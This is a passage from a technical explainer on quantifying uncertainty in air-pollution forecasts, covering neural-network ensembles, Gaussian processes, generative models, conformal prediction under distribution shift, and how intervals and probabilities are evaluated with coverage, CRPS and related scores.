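The first part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior, so the weights stay uncertain unless the data support a narrower range. The second part favours weights that make the training data D probable. An exact solution cannot be computed for all but small networks, so modellers use the best q within a simple family such as bell curves. To make a forecast, they draw a set of weights from q, run the network, and repeat. Murad and colleagues did this 1,000 times per forecast. The network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one, because each weight has a centre and a width. It also takes longer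 to train and is sensitive to its settings.

Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar effect from an ordinary network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Normally all the units are switched back on for forecasting, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random, so each run uses a different part of the network and gives a slightly different forecast. Murad and colleagues switched off half the units and again ran the network 1,000 times. Only one network needs training, but the spread of the forecasts depends partly on choices unrelated to air quality, such as the dropout rate and the size of the network.

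A deep ensemble is a set of networks that are trained on the same data but start from different random weights. Murad and colleagues trained ten, which took ten times the computing and storage of a single network. Modellers can compress an ensemble into one network, but this loses some information about uncertainty.

Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) needs one training run. Training adjusts a network's weights in small, noisy steps, and with a suitable step size the weights keep moving among solutions that fit the data about equally well. SWAG records the average of the weights along this path and how much they vary, uses these to define a Gaussian distribution, and samples new networks from it.

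Whatever the source of the networks, Murad and colleagues combine them in the same way. If network i predicts a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and there are M networks, then

combined mean μ = (1/M) · Σ μᵢ

combined variance = (1/M) · Σ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ²

The combined variance is the average of the networks' variances (the noise) plus the variance of their means (the disagreement). If three networks predict 20, 26 and 32 µg/m³, each with a standard deviation of 4, the combined mean is 26. The noise contributes 16 to the variance and the disagreement 24, so the combined variance is 40 and the standard deviation is about 6.3. The 90% interval runs from about 16 to 36 µg/m³, compared with about 19 to 33 if the forecaster used the noise alone.

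To decide whether to issue a warning, the forecaster can instead average the three networks' probabilities of exceeding 35 µg/m³, which are 0.01%, 1.2% and 22.7%. The average is 8%, and nearly all of it comes from the network that predicted 32. The middle network alone would have given 1.2%. Three networks are too few for a reliable estimate, though, and dividing by M − 1 instead of M, the usual correction for small samples, would raise the measured disagreement between them from 24 to 36.

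None of these methods guarantees coverage. Murad and colleagues point out that the networks may agree about an input even when it is uncertain. If all ten members of an ensemble lack data on fires, all ten can forecast a clean day while smoke is on its way. Monte Carlo dropout also gave overconfident intervals in the time-series tests of *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026). Adversarial training partly remedies overconfidence by also training the network on inputs shifted slightly in the direction that most worsens its forecast. In Trondheim, it made the networks less prone to confident mistakes and added almost no computation. It helped less with forecasting whether pollution would pass a threshold, because smoothing the predictions doesn't help to catch rare events.

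### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process bases its forecast on how similar tomorrow is to each past case. The modeller chooses a formula, the kernel, that turns similarity in weather, season and recent pollution into a correlation. The forecast is a weighted combination of past measurements, and it is more uncertain when fewer past cases resemble tomorrow. A simple example has one past case, no measurement noise and an overall standard deviation of 15 µg/m³. If the correlation between that case and tomorrow is 0.9, the forecast's standard deviation is 15 × √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 6.5 µg/m³. If the correlation is 0.2, the standard deviation is 14.7 µg/m³, so the past case barely reduces the uncertainty.

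Gaussian process regression accounts for noise and lack of data in one calculation, and its intervals are accurate if the kernel and the assumed normal distribution suit the data. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so going from one year of hourly data to ten multiplies it by a thousand. Murad and colleagues found that it needed the most computation of the methods they tried. Approximations that use only some of the cases reduce the work.

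### Ensembles of chemistry-transport models

Physics-based simulations can also form an ensemble if forecasters run them with different weather, emissions or chemistry. In the 2000s, research groups built ozone ensembles by running one model with several weather forecasts and with higher and lower emissions of nitrogen oxides, and by pooling models from different institutes. Nitrogen oxides were a natural choice because the same extra emissions can raise ozone downwind and lower it in a city centre. Pooling models also varies the chemistry and the numerical methods, which are harder to perturb than an emission total.

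The raw spread of such an ensemble is rarely a usable interval. It reflects only the inputs that the forecasters varied, and the members share biases. Forecasters therefore correct it with past measurements. In a common form of correction, if the ensemble has a mean m and a spread s, the corrected forecast is a bell curve with

mean = a + b × m and variance = c + d × s²

The forecaster fits a, b, c and d to past forecasts and the concentrations later observed. For example, suppose an ensemble has a mean of 30 µg/m³ and a standard deviation of 4, and past forecasts ran 5 too low. If the fit gives a = 5, b = 1, c = 9 and d = 2, the corrected mean is 5 + 1 × 30 = 35, and the corrected standard deviation is √(9 + 2 × 4²) ≈ 6.4. The chance of exceeding 35 rises from 11% to 50%. If the ensemble's spread has been unrelated to the size of its errors, d will be near zero and the prediction intervals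 will have nearly the same width every day.

Pollution data are skewed, so a bell curve fits them poorly. Murad and colleagues describe an earlier project that perturbed the emissions in a European forecasting system. The project then applied a Box-Cox transformation, one of a family of adjustments that includes the logarithm, to remove the skew before correcting the distribution. Another project searched a large pool of models for the subset whose spread best matched past errors.

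Running a full chemistry simulation many times a day often takes too much computing time, but an analog ensemble needs only one run per day. The forecaster searches an archive for past days on which the same model predicted similar pollution, wind and temperature, and uses the measurements from those days as the ensemble. If PM2.5 exceeded 55.5 µg/m³ on 8 of the 20 most similar days, the forecast probability is 40%. Because the ensemble consists of measurements, the method removes the model's usual bias without a separate correction. It needs a long archive from an unchanged model, and it performs poorly in a record smoke episode because the closest matches in the archive are all milder.

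### Generative models

The corrected simulations and neural networks described above usually give a separate range for each place. A generative model generates whole maps, each showing one possible version of tomorrow's air quality.

The method that Kheder and colleagues used for Foehn, flow matching, learns to turn random noise into a map. In training, the modeller takes a real map x₁ and a field of noise x₀ and places a point on the straight line between them:

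x_τ = (1 − τ) × x₀ + τ × x₁, with τ between 0 and 1

Here τ marks the position along the line. The network takes x_τ, the present pollution, the weather forecast and the other inputs, and predicts the direction x₁ − x₀. To make a forecast, the modeller starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions to a finished map. Foehn takes four steps, which start at τ = 0, 0.03, 0.17 and 0.53. Starting from a different noise field gives a different map.

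The training loss is squared error, which flattens peaks in an ordinary forecast. It flattens them less here because the averaging applies to the direction at each step of the path, not to the finished map. At the start of the path every outcome is still possible, so the best direction points towards their average. Further along, the half-formed map already leans towards one outcome, and the predicted direction takes it there. In the earlier example of a plume that will add 80 µg/m³ to one of two neighbouring cells, an ideal model would put the whole plume in the first cell in half its maps and in the second cell in the other half. Averaging the maps would again put 40 µg/m³ in both cells, which matches neither outcome. Foehn's ensemble mean is likewise smoother than its members and can miss the peak of an episode several days ahead.

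Sharp maps don't guarantee the right spread. After flow matching alone, the spread of Foehn's ensemble was only about half the size of its error one day ahead. Kheder and colleagues then continued training with a version of the CRPS, the error measure for whole distributions. For each training case the model drew two maps, and at each place the loss was

½ × (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ × |x₁ − x₂|

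where x₁ and x₂ are now the two forecasts and y is the true value. This is zero if the forecasts fall on either side of y, and otherwise it equals the miss of the nearer one. Forecasts that are too close together rarely fall on either side of y. Forecasts that are too far apart do so more often, but miss by more when they don't. Two passes through the data brought the spread up to 92% of the error on the 2021 validation data, and raised the error of the ensemble mean by 2%.

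Training Foehn took about 26 hours on 32 graphics processing units. Every ensemble member uses the same weather forecast, so the noise fields have to represent errors in that forecast based on what the network learned from past forecasts. The ensemble cannot use differences between weather forecasts to identify when the coming week is unusually hard to predict.

Diffusion models, a close relative, learn to remove noise from a map in stages. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (Abeysinghe, Munir and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that first makes a single forecast of particles over the Middle East and North Africa, then uses a diffusion module to add random refinements and produce several scenarios. The refinement, meant to sharpen peaks, cut the average error for PM2.5 only slightly, from 5.66 to 5.59 µg/m³, and improved the detection of days in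 the top tenth by 2.6%. None of the paper's three scores tests whether the scenarios spread as widely as they should.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from a finished model of any kind, including one that gives only a point forecast, and builds the interval from its past errors. Adjei, Abotsi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift*, applied the most common version, split conformal prediction, to a model that estimates PM2.5 across Africa. It has four steps:

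1. Set aside part of the past data for calibration (Adjei and colleagues kept a fifth) and train the model on the rest.
2. Run the model on the n calibration cases and record the absolute error of each.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and pick the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the miss rate that the forecaster will accept.
4. Add that error to each new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

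Suppose the absolute errors on 19 calibration days, in µg/m³, are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 14, 17 and 31. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The 18th smallest error is 17, so a forecast of 40 becomes an interval from 23 to 57. The same method can produce a one-sided limit. The school that wants an 80% upper limit would sort the signed errors (measurement minus forecast) and add the 16th smallest to its forecast.

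The calibration days have to be separate from the training days. A model fits its training days more closely than new ones, so using errors from the training days would make the interval too narrow.

### Why the interval covers 90%

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the 19 past errors and tomorrow's error are equally likely to come in any order. This is slightly weaker than assuming that the errors are independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

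If the 19 past errors and tomorrow's error are ranked from smallest to largest, ignoring ties, tomorrow's error is equally likely to hold any of the 20 positions. The interval fails only if tomorrow's error is larger than the 18th smallest of the past 19, which puts it in position 19 or 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, so the interval has a 90% probability of containing the measurement. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

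The argument does not depend on the model, the pollutant or the shape of the errors. A poor model's intervals still have the promised coverage, but they are wider. The 90% coverage is exact even for small samples, provided there are at least 9 calibration errors. A 99% interval needs at least 99. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide interval has the promised coverage.

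The probability is an average over all days and all possible calibration sets, so it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular kind of day. If 95% of days are clean and the intervals contain 93% of the measurements on those days, the overall figure is still 90% when the intervals contain only a third of the measurements on polluted days. The intervals would then be least reliable on polluted days, when a warning service needs them.

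The basic conformal method gives every day's interval the same width, so coverage is likely to differ between kinds of day. If the previous section's settled and unsettled days, with errors of 3 and 12 µg/m³, are equally common, a half-width of about 15.4 µg/m³ gives 90% coverage overall, but it covers practically all the settled days and only 80% of the unsettled ones. *GraphSVR* (Jahan, Navas T and colleagues, 2026) divides each past error by an estimate of how uncertain that day was, then multiplies the half-width calculated from these scaled errors by the estimate for the new day. With perfect estimates, the half-width would be 4.9 µg/m³ on settled days and 19.7 µg/m³ on unsettled ones, and each kind of day would have 90% coverage.

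The estimate can come from any of the methods above, such as the standard deviation of a mean-and-variance network. A forecaster can also start from a quantile-regression interval and widen or narrow both ends by a conformal margin. The quality of the estimate affects the width of the intervals. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* reports that intervals whose width varied with the predicted distribution were generally more efficient than intervals of constant width, except with Monte Carlo dropout.

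### When past errors stop resembling future ones

Air-pollution forecast errors violate exchangeability in several ways, most obviously by varying with the season. Errors from a clean, windy summer are small, so an interval built from them is too narrow for winter, when still air traps smoke near the ground. Errors on successive days are also similar, since the same stagnant weather can bias a model's forecasts all week.

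In *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms*, Choi (2026) measured how much this can reduce coverage. The task was to estimate carbon monoxide from cheap sensors and the weather, not to forecast it, using hourly readings from 347 days in 2004 and 2005. With a target of 90%, intervals from weekday data contained 86.7% of weekend measurements. Intervals from spring contained 75.1% of autumn measurements, and those from March and April 2004 contained only 43.7% of measurements a year later. Recalculating the margins with measurements from the new period, without changing the model, raised the three figures to between 88.6% and 89.9%. For the data from a year later, this required much wider intervals, with the top of a typical interval going from about 1.4 times the bottom to 3.6 times. The sensors also drifted over the year, so seasons and traffic don't account for all of the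 lost coverage.

A slow trend in emissions has the same effect, and a new rule can cause it overnight. For example, a model's errors might have a standard deviation of 6 µg/m³, and its 90% interval a half-width of 9.9 µg/m³. If a city then bans older diesel cars and PM2.5 falls by 8 µg/m³ for the same weather, the model, which learned from the old traffic, will forecast 8 µg/m³ too high on average, and coverage will drop to about 62%. These forecasts err on the side of caution. If a power station reopened, the errors would shift the other way, and more measurements would fall above the interval.

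The assumption also fails between places. Adjei and colleagues tested their model's intervals at monitors that were not in its training data. Against a target of 90%, coverage was 90–91% in northern, western and southern Africa but 65.3% in East Africa, where humidity and the depth of the air layer near the ground differed most from the training data. The East African intervals were the widest, at 73 µg/m³, but still far too narrow. Nearby monitors cause a milder problem because their errors are similar. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) reports that spatial dependence accounted for 67% of the variance that a model of annual PM2.5 left unexplained at 723 US monitors. A new monitor inside a dense network is therefore an easier case than one far from any other.

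*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the loss of coverage can't exceed a weighted measure of how far the calibration cases and the new case depart from exchangeability. This explains why small changes reduce coverage only slightly. But forecasters rarely know the size of the departure in advance, so a city can't use the bound to judge how far to trust tomorrow's interval.

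### Repairs

The simplest repair is a rolling window, which calculates each interval from only the most recent errors so that its width follows the season. Jahan and colleagues use this method in their forecasts of particles at 37 stations in Delhi and 18 in Mumbai. Their published examples show intervals that widen in volatile periods, but they give no coverage rates. The length of the window is a compromise between reliable coverage and recent data. With 19 errors, the true coverage of any one interval typically lies within about 6.5 percentage points of 90%, and with 199 errors within about 2. But 199 days reach back more than half a year, into a different season.

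Another method keeps all the errors but gives recent ones more weight. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), this suits gradual drift whose form is unknown. The forecaster adds up the weights, starting with the smallest error, and stops when they reach 90% of the total.

Weights can also favour past days that resemble tomorrow. If only the mix of weather has changed, and the same weather still brings the same pollution, weighting each past error by

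w(x) = (how common conditions x are now) / (how common they were in the calibration data)

restores the guarantee. The forecaster has to estimate this ratio, and the condition rules out the diesel ban, after which the same weather brings different pollution. In Choi's spring-to-autumn test, weights of this kind lowered coverage slightly, from 75.1% to 73.3%. A more elaborate correction, which also used only new sensor readings and no new reference measurements, lowered it to 70.8%. Fresh measurements of the pollutant itself did far more good than either.

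Adaptive conformal inference uses each new measurement to adjust the miss rate. The forecaster starts with a working miss rate α₁ of, say, 10%, and after each day updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − missₜ)

α is the target miss rate, missₜ is 1 if the measurement fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets how fast the working rate changes. With α = 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 10.5%, which narrows the interval a little.

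This gives a coverage guarantee that doesn't require exchangeability. Once the working rate falls below zero, the interval covers every possible value, so misses stop and the rate climbs again. Once it passes 100%, the interval is empty and every day is a miss, so the rate falls. The rate therefore stays bounded, and since a miss moves it nine times as far as a hit, there must be about one miss for every nine hits in the long run. With γ = 0.05, the share of misses over a year is within about 5 percentage points of 10%, however pollution levels change. But the guarantee applies only to the average over time, and the method widens its intervals only after a miss. The first day of a smoke episode can still fall outside its interval, and a long clean spell beforehand makes that more likely because the intervals will have been shrinking.

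Calibrating separately by pollution level avoids averaging over clean and polluted days. The forecaster groups past days by their forecasts, for example by air-quality band, and takes the margin for a new day from the group that matches its forecast. If the errors within each group are exchangeable, every group gets 90% coverage. The groups must be based on the forecast because the measurement isn't known when the interval is issued. A day forecast as "Moderate" gets its margin from the "Moderate" group even if it turns out hazardous, so the method doesn't guarantee 90% coverage for hazardous days. Each group also needs enough cases. A station with 365 calibration days, 8 of them with forecasts above 55.5 µg/m³, has one error too few in that group for a finite 90% interval, which requires 9.

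Adjusting prediction intervals cannot fix a forecast that no longer tracks pollution levels. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* makes this point about sudden changes, and treats volatile coverage as a sign that the regime has changed rather than as a problem to fix by tuning. In air quality, that would mean retraining the model on the new conditions and collecting new forecast errors before relying on its intervals again.

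### The methods side by side

Conformal prediction is the only method here whose coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the model being right, and it can be applied to the output of any of the others.

| Method | What modellers fit | Output | Uncertainty captured | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | A model for each quantile | Quantiles | Noise in the data | Low, but extreme quantiles need many cases |
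| Mean-and-variance network | One network with two outputs | Bell curve | Noise in the data | Low |
| Bayesian network | A distribution for each weight | Mix of bell curves | Noise and model | Twice the parameters, slow training, many runs |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | Mix of bell curves | Noise and, roughly, model | Many runs per forecast |
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | Mix of bell curves | Noise and model | Training and running every network |
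| SWAG | One network and a bell curve over its weights | Mix of bell curves | Noise and, roughly, model | Many runs per forecast |
| Gaussian process | A similarity formula | Bell curve | Noise and lack of similar cases | Grows with the cube of the data |
| Corrected simulation ensemble | A correction to mean and spread | Full distribution | The inputs that forecasters vary, plus typical past errors | One full simulation per member |
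| Analog ensemble | A rule for finding similar days | Past measurements | Past errors after similar forecasts | A long archive from one model |
| Generative model | A network that turns noise into maps | Set of possible maps | Range of outcomes in the training data | Heavy training, several steps per map |
| Conformal prediction | Nothing beyond the original model | Interval | Past errors of every origin | Data set aside for calibration |

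## How intervals and probabilities are checked

Every method in the table can produce a 90% interval for tomorrow, but one measurement can't show whether the 90% is right, because a correct 90% interval still misses one day in ten. Forecasters have to check intervals and probabilities over many days, and the result depends heavily on which days they include and how they group them.

### Coverage and width

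Coverage is the share of measurements that fall inside their forecast intervals. If 657 of 730 daily measurements do, coverage is 90%. Mean width is the average distance between an interval's two ends. Neither figure means much alone. An agency could reach 90% coverage by forecasting "0 to 2,000 µg/m³" on nine days out of ten and "exactly 3,000" on the tenth. A point forecast, read as an interval, has a width of zero but almost never contains the measurement.

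Even the two figures together can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a series whose volatility changes from step to step and made 100,000 forecasts with each of three kinds of 95% interval:

| How the interval was built | Coverage | Mean width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution of the next value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
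| The same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| As narrow as possible on average, with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The narrowest interval looks best when intervals are judged by coverage and width, but it shrinks to a single point when the next value is most uncertain. A pollution service using such intervals would look most precise on the days when nobody could tell whether smoke would arrive.

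The interval score in the last column exposes the trick. For an interval from l to u, a measurement y and a permitted miss rate α,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

A lower interval score is better. For a 90% interval, each µg/m³ by which the measurement falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 µg/m³ of width. An interval from 20 to 60 scores 40 if the measurement is 50, and 40 + 20 × 5 = 140 if it is 65. The score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends, multiplied by 2/α, so a model trained with pinball loss on those two quantiles is already minimising it.

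### Sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed the principle that most of the field now follows, which is that forecast distributions should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Calibration depends on how the forecasts compare with measurements, while sharpness depends on the forecasts alone, so sharpness is only desirable in a calibrated forecast.

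Their simulation shows why calibration isn't enough. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew a mean at random and then a value scattered around it. An "ideal" forecaster knew each round's mean, while a "climatological" one knew only the long-run distribution of values and issued the same forecast every time. The two forecasters' 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of the values, respectively, but the climatological intervals were 41% wider. Similarly, an air-quality forecast that gives the same range for every day in January may be well calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which day to hold the sports event.

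The principle began as a conjecture. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) explains that, among autocalibrated forecasts, the sharpest also has the lowest loss. Autocalibration requires that, on all the days when the forecaster issues a particular distribution, the measurements follow that distribution. Calibration on average is not enough for this result, as the narrowest interval in Gneiting and Raftery's simulation shows.

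### Where measurements fall in the forecast distribution

A forecast that gives a full distribution allows a more detailed check than coverage. For each day, the forecaster records the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the eventual measurement, which is called the probability integral transform. If the forecast put 70% of its probability at or below the measurement, the value is 0.7. With calibrated forecasts, a tenth of these values fall in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1, so their histogram is flat.

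The shape of an uneven histogram can suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. A U shape often means the distributions are too narrow, so too many measurements land in the tails. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means the forecasts are biased. For an ensemble, forecasters instead plot the rank of the measurement among the members. A four-member ensemble has five possible ranks, each of which should occur on about 20% of days.

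A flat histogram doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. One of the forecasters in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation was biased upwards in a third of cases, biased downwards in another third and too uncertain in the rest. The errors cancelled out, so the histogram was nearly flat and the 90% intervals had 89.5% coverage, although none of the forecasts was right. A model that overpredicts in summer and underpredicts in winter can produce a flat histogram in much the same way.

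### The spread-skill ratio

The spread-skill ratio compares an ensemble's spread with the error of its mean. For M members,

ratio = √((M + 1)/M) × spread / RMSE of the ensemble mean

The square root corrects for ensemble size. Suppose four members and the measurement all come from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 10 µg/m³. The mean of the four members differs slightly from the distribution's mean, so its RMSE is 10 × √(1 + 1/4) ≈ 11.2. The uncorrected ratio is therefore 10/11.2 ≈ 0.89, even though the ensemble is well calibrated. The correction raises it to 1.

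A ratio below 1 suggests overconfidence, but *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning weather model, warns that bias makes the ratio harder to interpret. If the ensemble above were also biased 10 µg/m³ low, its ratio would fall to about 0.75 even though its spread was right. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) adds that a ratio of 1 is necessary but not sufficient for calibration. The ratio is also an average over days, so days with too much spread can offset days with too little. In the earlier section's example, errors were 3 µg/m³ on settled days and 12 µg/m³ on unsettled days, with equal numbers of each. A large ensemble with a spread of 8.7 µg/m³ every day would have a ratio of 1 despite being far too wide on the settled days and too narrow on the unsettled ones.

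### Exceedance probabilities and proper scores

To check forecast probabilities of exceeding a limit, forecasters group days by forecast probability and calculate how often the limit was exceeded in each group. A reliability diagram plots these frequencies against the forecast probabilities, and the points for a calibrated forecast lie on the diagonal. If PM2.5 exceeded the limit on 45 of 150 days with a forecast near 20%, the observed frequency is 30%, so the point lies above the diagonal and the forecast probabilities were too low.

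A forecast of 10% every day lies on the diagonal of a reliability diagram if one day in ten exceeds the limit, so the diagram should be shown with a measure of sharpness. *Radar Maxima* (2025), a paper on heavy-rain forecasts, divides the standard deviation of the forecast probabilities by the standard deviation of the outcomes, which are coded as 0 or 1, so the constant 10% forecast scores 0.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number, and lower scores are better. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 34% scores 0.44 if pollution exceeds the limit and 0.12 if it doesn't.

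Squaring the difference between p and o makes the Brier score proper. A score is proper if forecasters get the best result, on average, by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is 34%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, reporting 34% gives an expected score of 0.224, reporting 20% gives 0.244 and reporting 0% gives 0.34. If the score were the absolute difference between p and o, reporting 34% would give 0.449 and reporting 0% would give 0.34, so the forecaster would do best by reporting no risk. Gneiting and Raftery give another example of an improper score, the squared error plus the variance of the forecast. It penalises uncertainty as well as error, so the forecaster does best by claiming no uncertainty at all.

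### CRPS

The CRPS extends the Brier score to a whole distribution by adding up the Brier scores for every possible limit. It is proper, and it is in the same units as the pollutant. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ × [ z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve there. For a forecast with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and a measurement of 38, z is 0.8, Φ(z) is 0.788 and φ(z) is 0.290. The score is 10 × (0.461 + 0.579 − 0.564) ≈ 4.8. A point forecast of 30 scores its absolute error, 8.

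One day is a poor guide, since the point forecast would have scored a perfect 0 had the measurement been 30. The last column below gives the average score if the measurements really do scatter around 30 with a standard deviation of 10:

| Forecast | Measurement 38 | Measurement 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast of 30 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Mean 30, standard deviation 3 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
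| Mean 30, standard deviation 10 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Mean 30, standard deviation 30 | 7.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

The honest standard deviation wins on average. An overconfident distribution still beats the point forecast, while a very vague one does slightly worse.

For an ensemble, CRPS is the average distance between the members and the measurement, minus half the average distance between members. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) points out that the simplest version of this formula favours models with too little spread, because it counts each member's zero distance from itself. The effect is large in small ensembles. With four members and a true standard deviation of 10, the simplest version gives the best average score to an ensemble with a spread of about 6.3. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes this bias.

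### What an average hides

Average coverage can hide failure on polluted days. For example, if one day in ten is forecast to be polluted, and 90% intervals contain the observed value on 98% of the days forecast to be clean but only 18% of those forecast to be polluted, average coverage is still 90%.

The remedy is to report coverage separately for each group that matters. Coverage by season can reveal models trained mostly on summer data, and coverage by site can reveal those that work only where monitors are dense. *Bayesian Source Apportionment of Spatio-temporal air pollution data* (2025), for example, calculated coverage separately for each pollutant at each of 32 stations. Coverage by predicted level shows whether the intervals still contain the observed value as often as they should when the forecast is high. Islam and colleagues, whose intervals for Bangladesh covered 88.6% of days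 overall, caution that this average over the test set doesn't guarantee equal coverage in every air-quality category.

Coverage measured on a small group of forecasts can look wrong by chance. If a station's true coverage is 90%, its measured coverage over 365 independent days will still fall outside roughly 87–93% about one time in twenty. Among 100 such stations, about five should fall outside that range.

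### The trap of sorting by what happened

Even a perfect forecast looks bad when it is checked only on the days that turned out most polluted. In the earlier example, PM2.5 at a station averages 25 µg/m³ with a standard deviation of 15, and the forecasts are calibrated, with a standard deviation of 9 and errors of 12. On days with a forecast of 36, measurements average 36. But on days with a measurement of 55, forecasts average only 36, because on most such days the predictable part of the pollution was moderately high and the unpredictable part raised it further. Among all days above 55, the 90% intervals contain only about 36% of the measurements, even though the model has no flaw. Low coverage therefore proves a fault when the days are selected by a high forecast, but not when they are selected by a high measurement.

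Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can reverse their ranking. They compared a perfect forecast with an "extremist" one that always added 2.5 standard deviations to it. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecast and 6.96 for the extremist, but among the highest 5% of outcomes it was 2.12 and 1.61. The extremist also had the better CRPS on those cases. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, forecasters who face scrutiny only after disasters gain by exaggerating, because nobody checks their false alarms.

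Air-quality papers regularly score forecasts on only the hours with the highest measurements. *OmniPMNet* (2026) reports the error over the tenth of station-hours with the highest measured PM10. In *Same-Hour Estimation and Multi-Horizon Forecasting of PM2.5 in Beijing*, Wang and Du (2026) found that their best model beat persistence by 17.6% a day ahead over all hours, but that persistence did better among hours measured at 242 µg/m³ or more, with an RMSE of 185 against 218. They take this as a sign that severe episodes remain hard to predict. That may well be true, but the comparison can't establish it, because selecting the highest outcomes favours whichever method makes more high forecasts, right or wrong. Persistence copies the latest reading, so its forecasts vary as widely as the measurements, while a model trained on squared error makes forecasts closer to the average.

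Sorting by the forecast avoids the problem. Another remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores only for limits above a chosen level but still counts every day, including days with a false alarm. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, it again ranked the perfect forecast ahead of the extremist, at 0.018 against 0.575. However, a forecaster who issued the same distribution every time scored 0.019, almost the same as the perfect forecast. In their further experiments, tests based on weighted scores were generally no better at detecting the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores.

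### Designing a fair test

A fair test gives the model only the data it would have had when making the forecast. Air quality at 3 p.m. is close to air quality at 2 p.m., so a random split of hourly data puts near-copies of the test cases in the training set. Wang and Du split four years of readings from 12 Beijing stations by date, using the first 70% for training, the next 15% for calibration and the last 15% for testing. They kept all stations for a given hour in the same part, because a training reading from one station would reveal the test reading at a nearby one. They filled gaps in the inputs using training data only.

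Inputs can also leak information about the target. Wang and Du's model had an RMSE of 14.0 µg/m³ when it could use the PM10 reading from the same hour as the PM2.5 value it was predicting, compared with 20.1 for their best forecast one hour ahead. PM2.5 is part of PM10, so the lower error reflects a cross-check between sensors rather than a forecast. Their forecasts also used weather measured at the time of issue, and they note that a working 24-hour system would need weather forecasts, which have their own errors.

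To test a model meant for places it hasn't seen, whole stations have to be left out of training. Wang and Du held out each station in turn and found almost no loss of accuracy. But all 12 stations are in one city, and the model could still use the held-out station's own recent PM2.5, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy in places without a monitor. Liu, Köykkä and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Estimating aerosol particle number size distributions from PM2.5 with physics-regularized flow matching*. They trained at a forest station in Finland and tested in Helsinki, where estimates of the smallest particles failed.

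Error bars also need to account for correlation between days. If the correlation between one day's forecast error and the next is 0.6 and fades steadily after that, 730 test days give about as precise an estimate of the average error as 180 independent days would. Researchers can allow for this with a block bootstrap, which redraws the test data many times in long stretches and records how much the result changes. Wang and Du used blocks of 168 hours, so that each kept a week of weather together. For their one-hour forecast, the RMSE of 20.1 had a 95% interval from 16.1 to 24.5. The model's improvement over persistence on the same redrawn weeks had a much tighter interval, 4.9% to 6.6%, because weeks that are hard to forecast raise the errors of both.

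Stations also need to be resampled in blocks, since neighbouring stations share their weather. Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, resampled whole countries in Europe and whole states in the US. Error bars from block resampling can still be too narrow. *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* tested its block-based error bars by adding a known effect to real data, and they contained that effect between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the comparison.

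Monahan and da Silva's main result is that the choice of test design can change which model performs best. They forecast daily PM10 at 425 European stations with persistence, a classical time-series model and boosted decision trees, and compared two legitimate designs, training once on older data and retraining every month as new data arrived. They scored both designs on the same days, yet the best model differed at 35% of stations. With nine candidate models, it differed at 60%. The rankings changed most where the models were nearly tied, so a narrow win in a single design is weak evidence that a model is better.

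### What to compare with

A score means little without a baseline, because a CRPS of 5 µg/m³ is poor at a clean rural site and excellent in Delhi in November. Researchers often report a skill score,

skill = 1 − (score of the forecast / score of the baseline)

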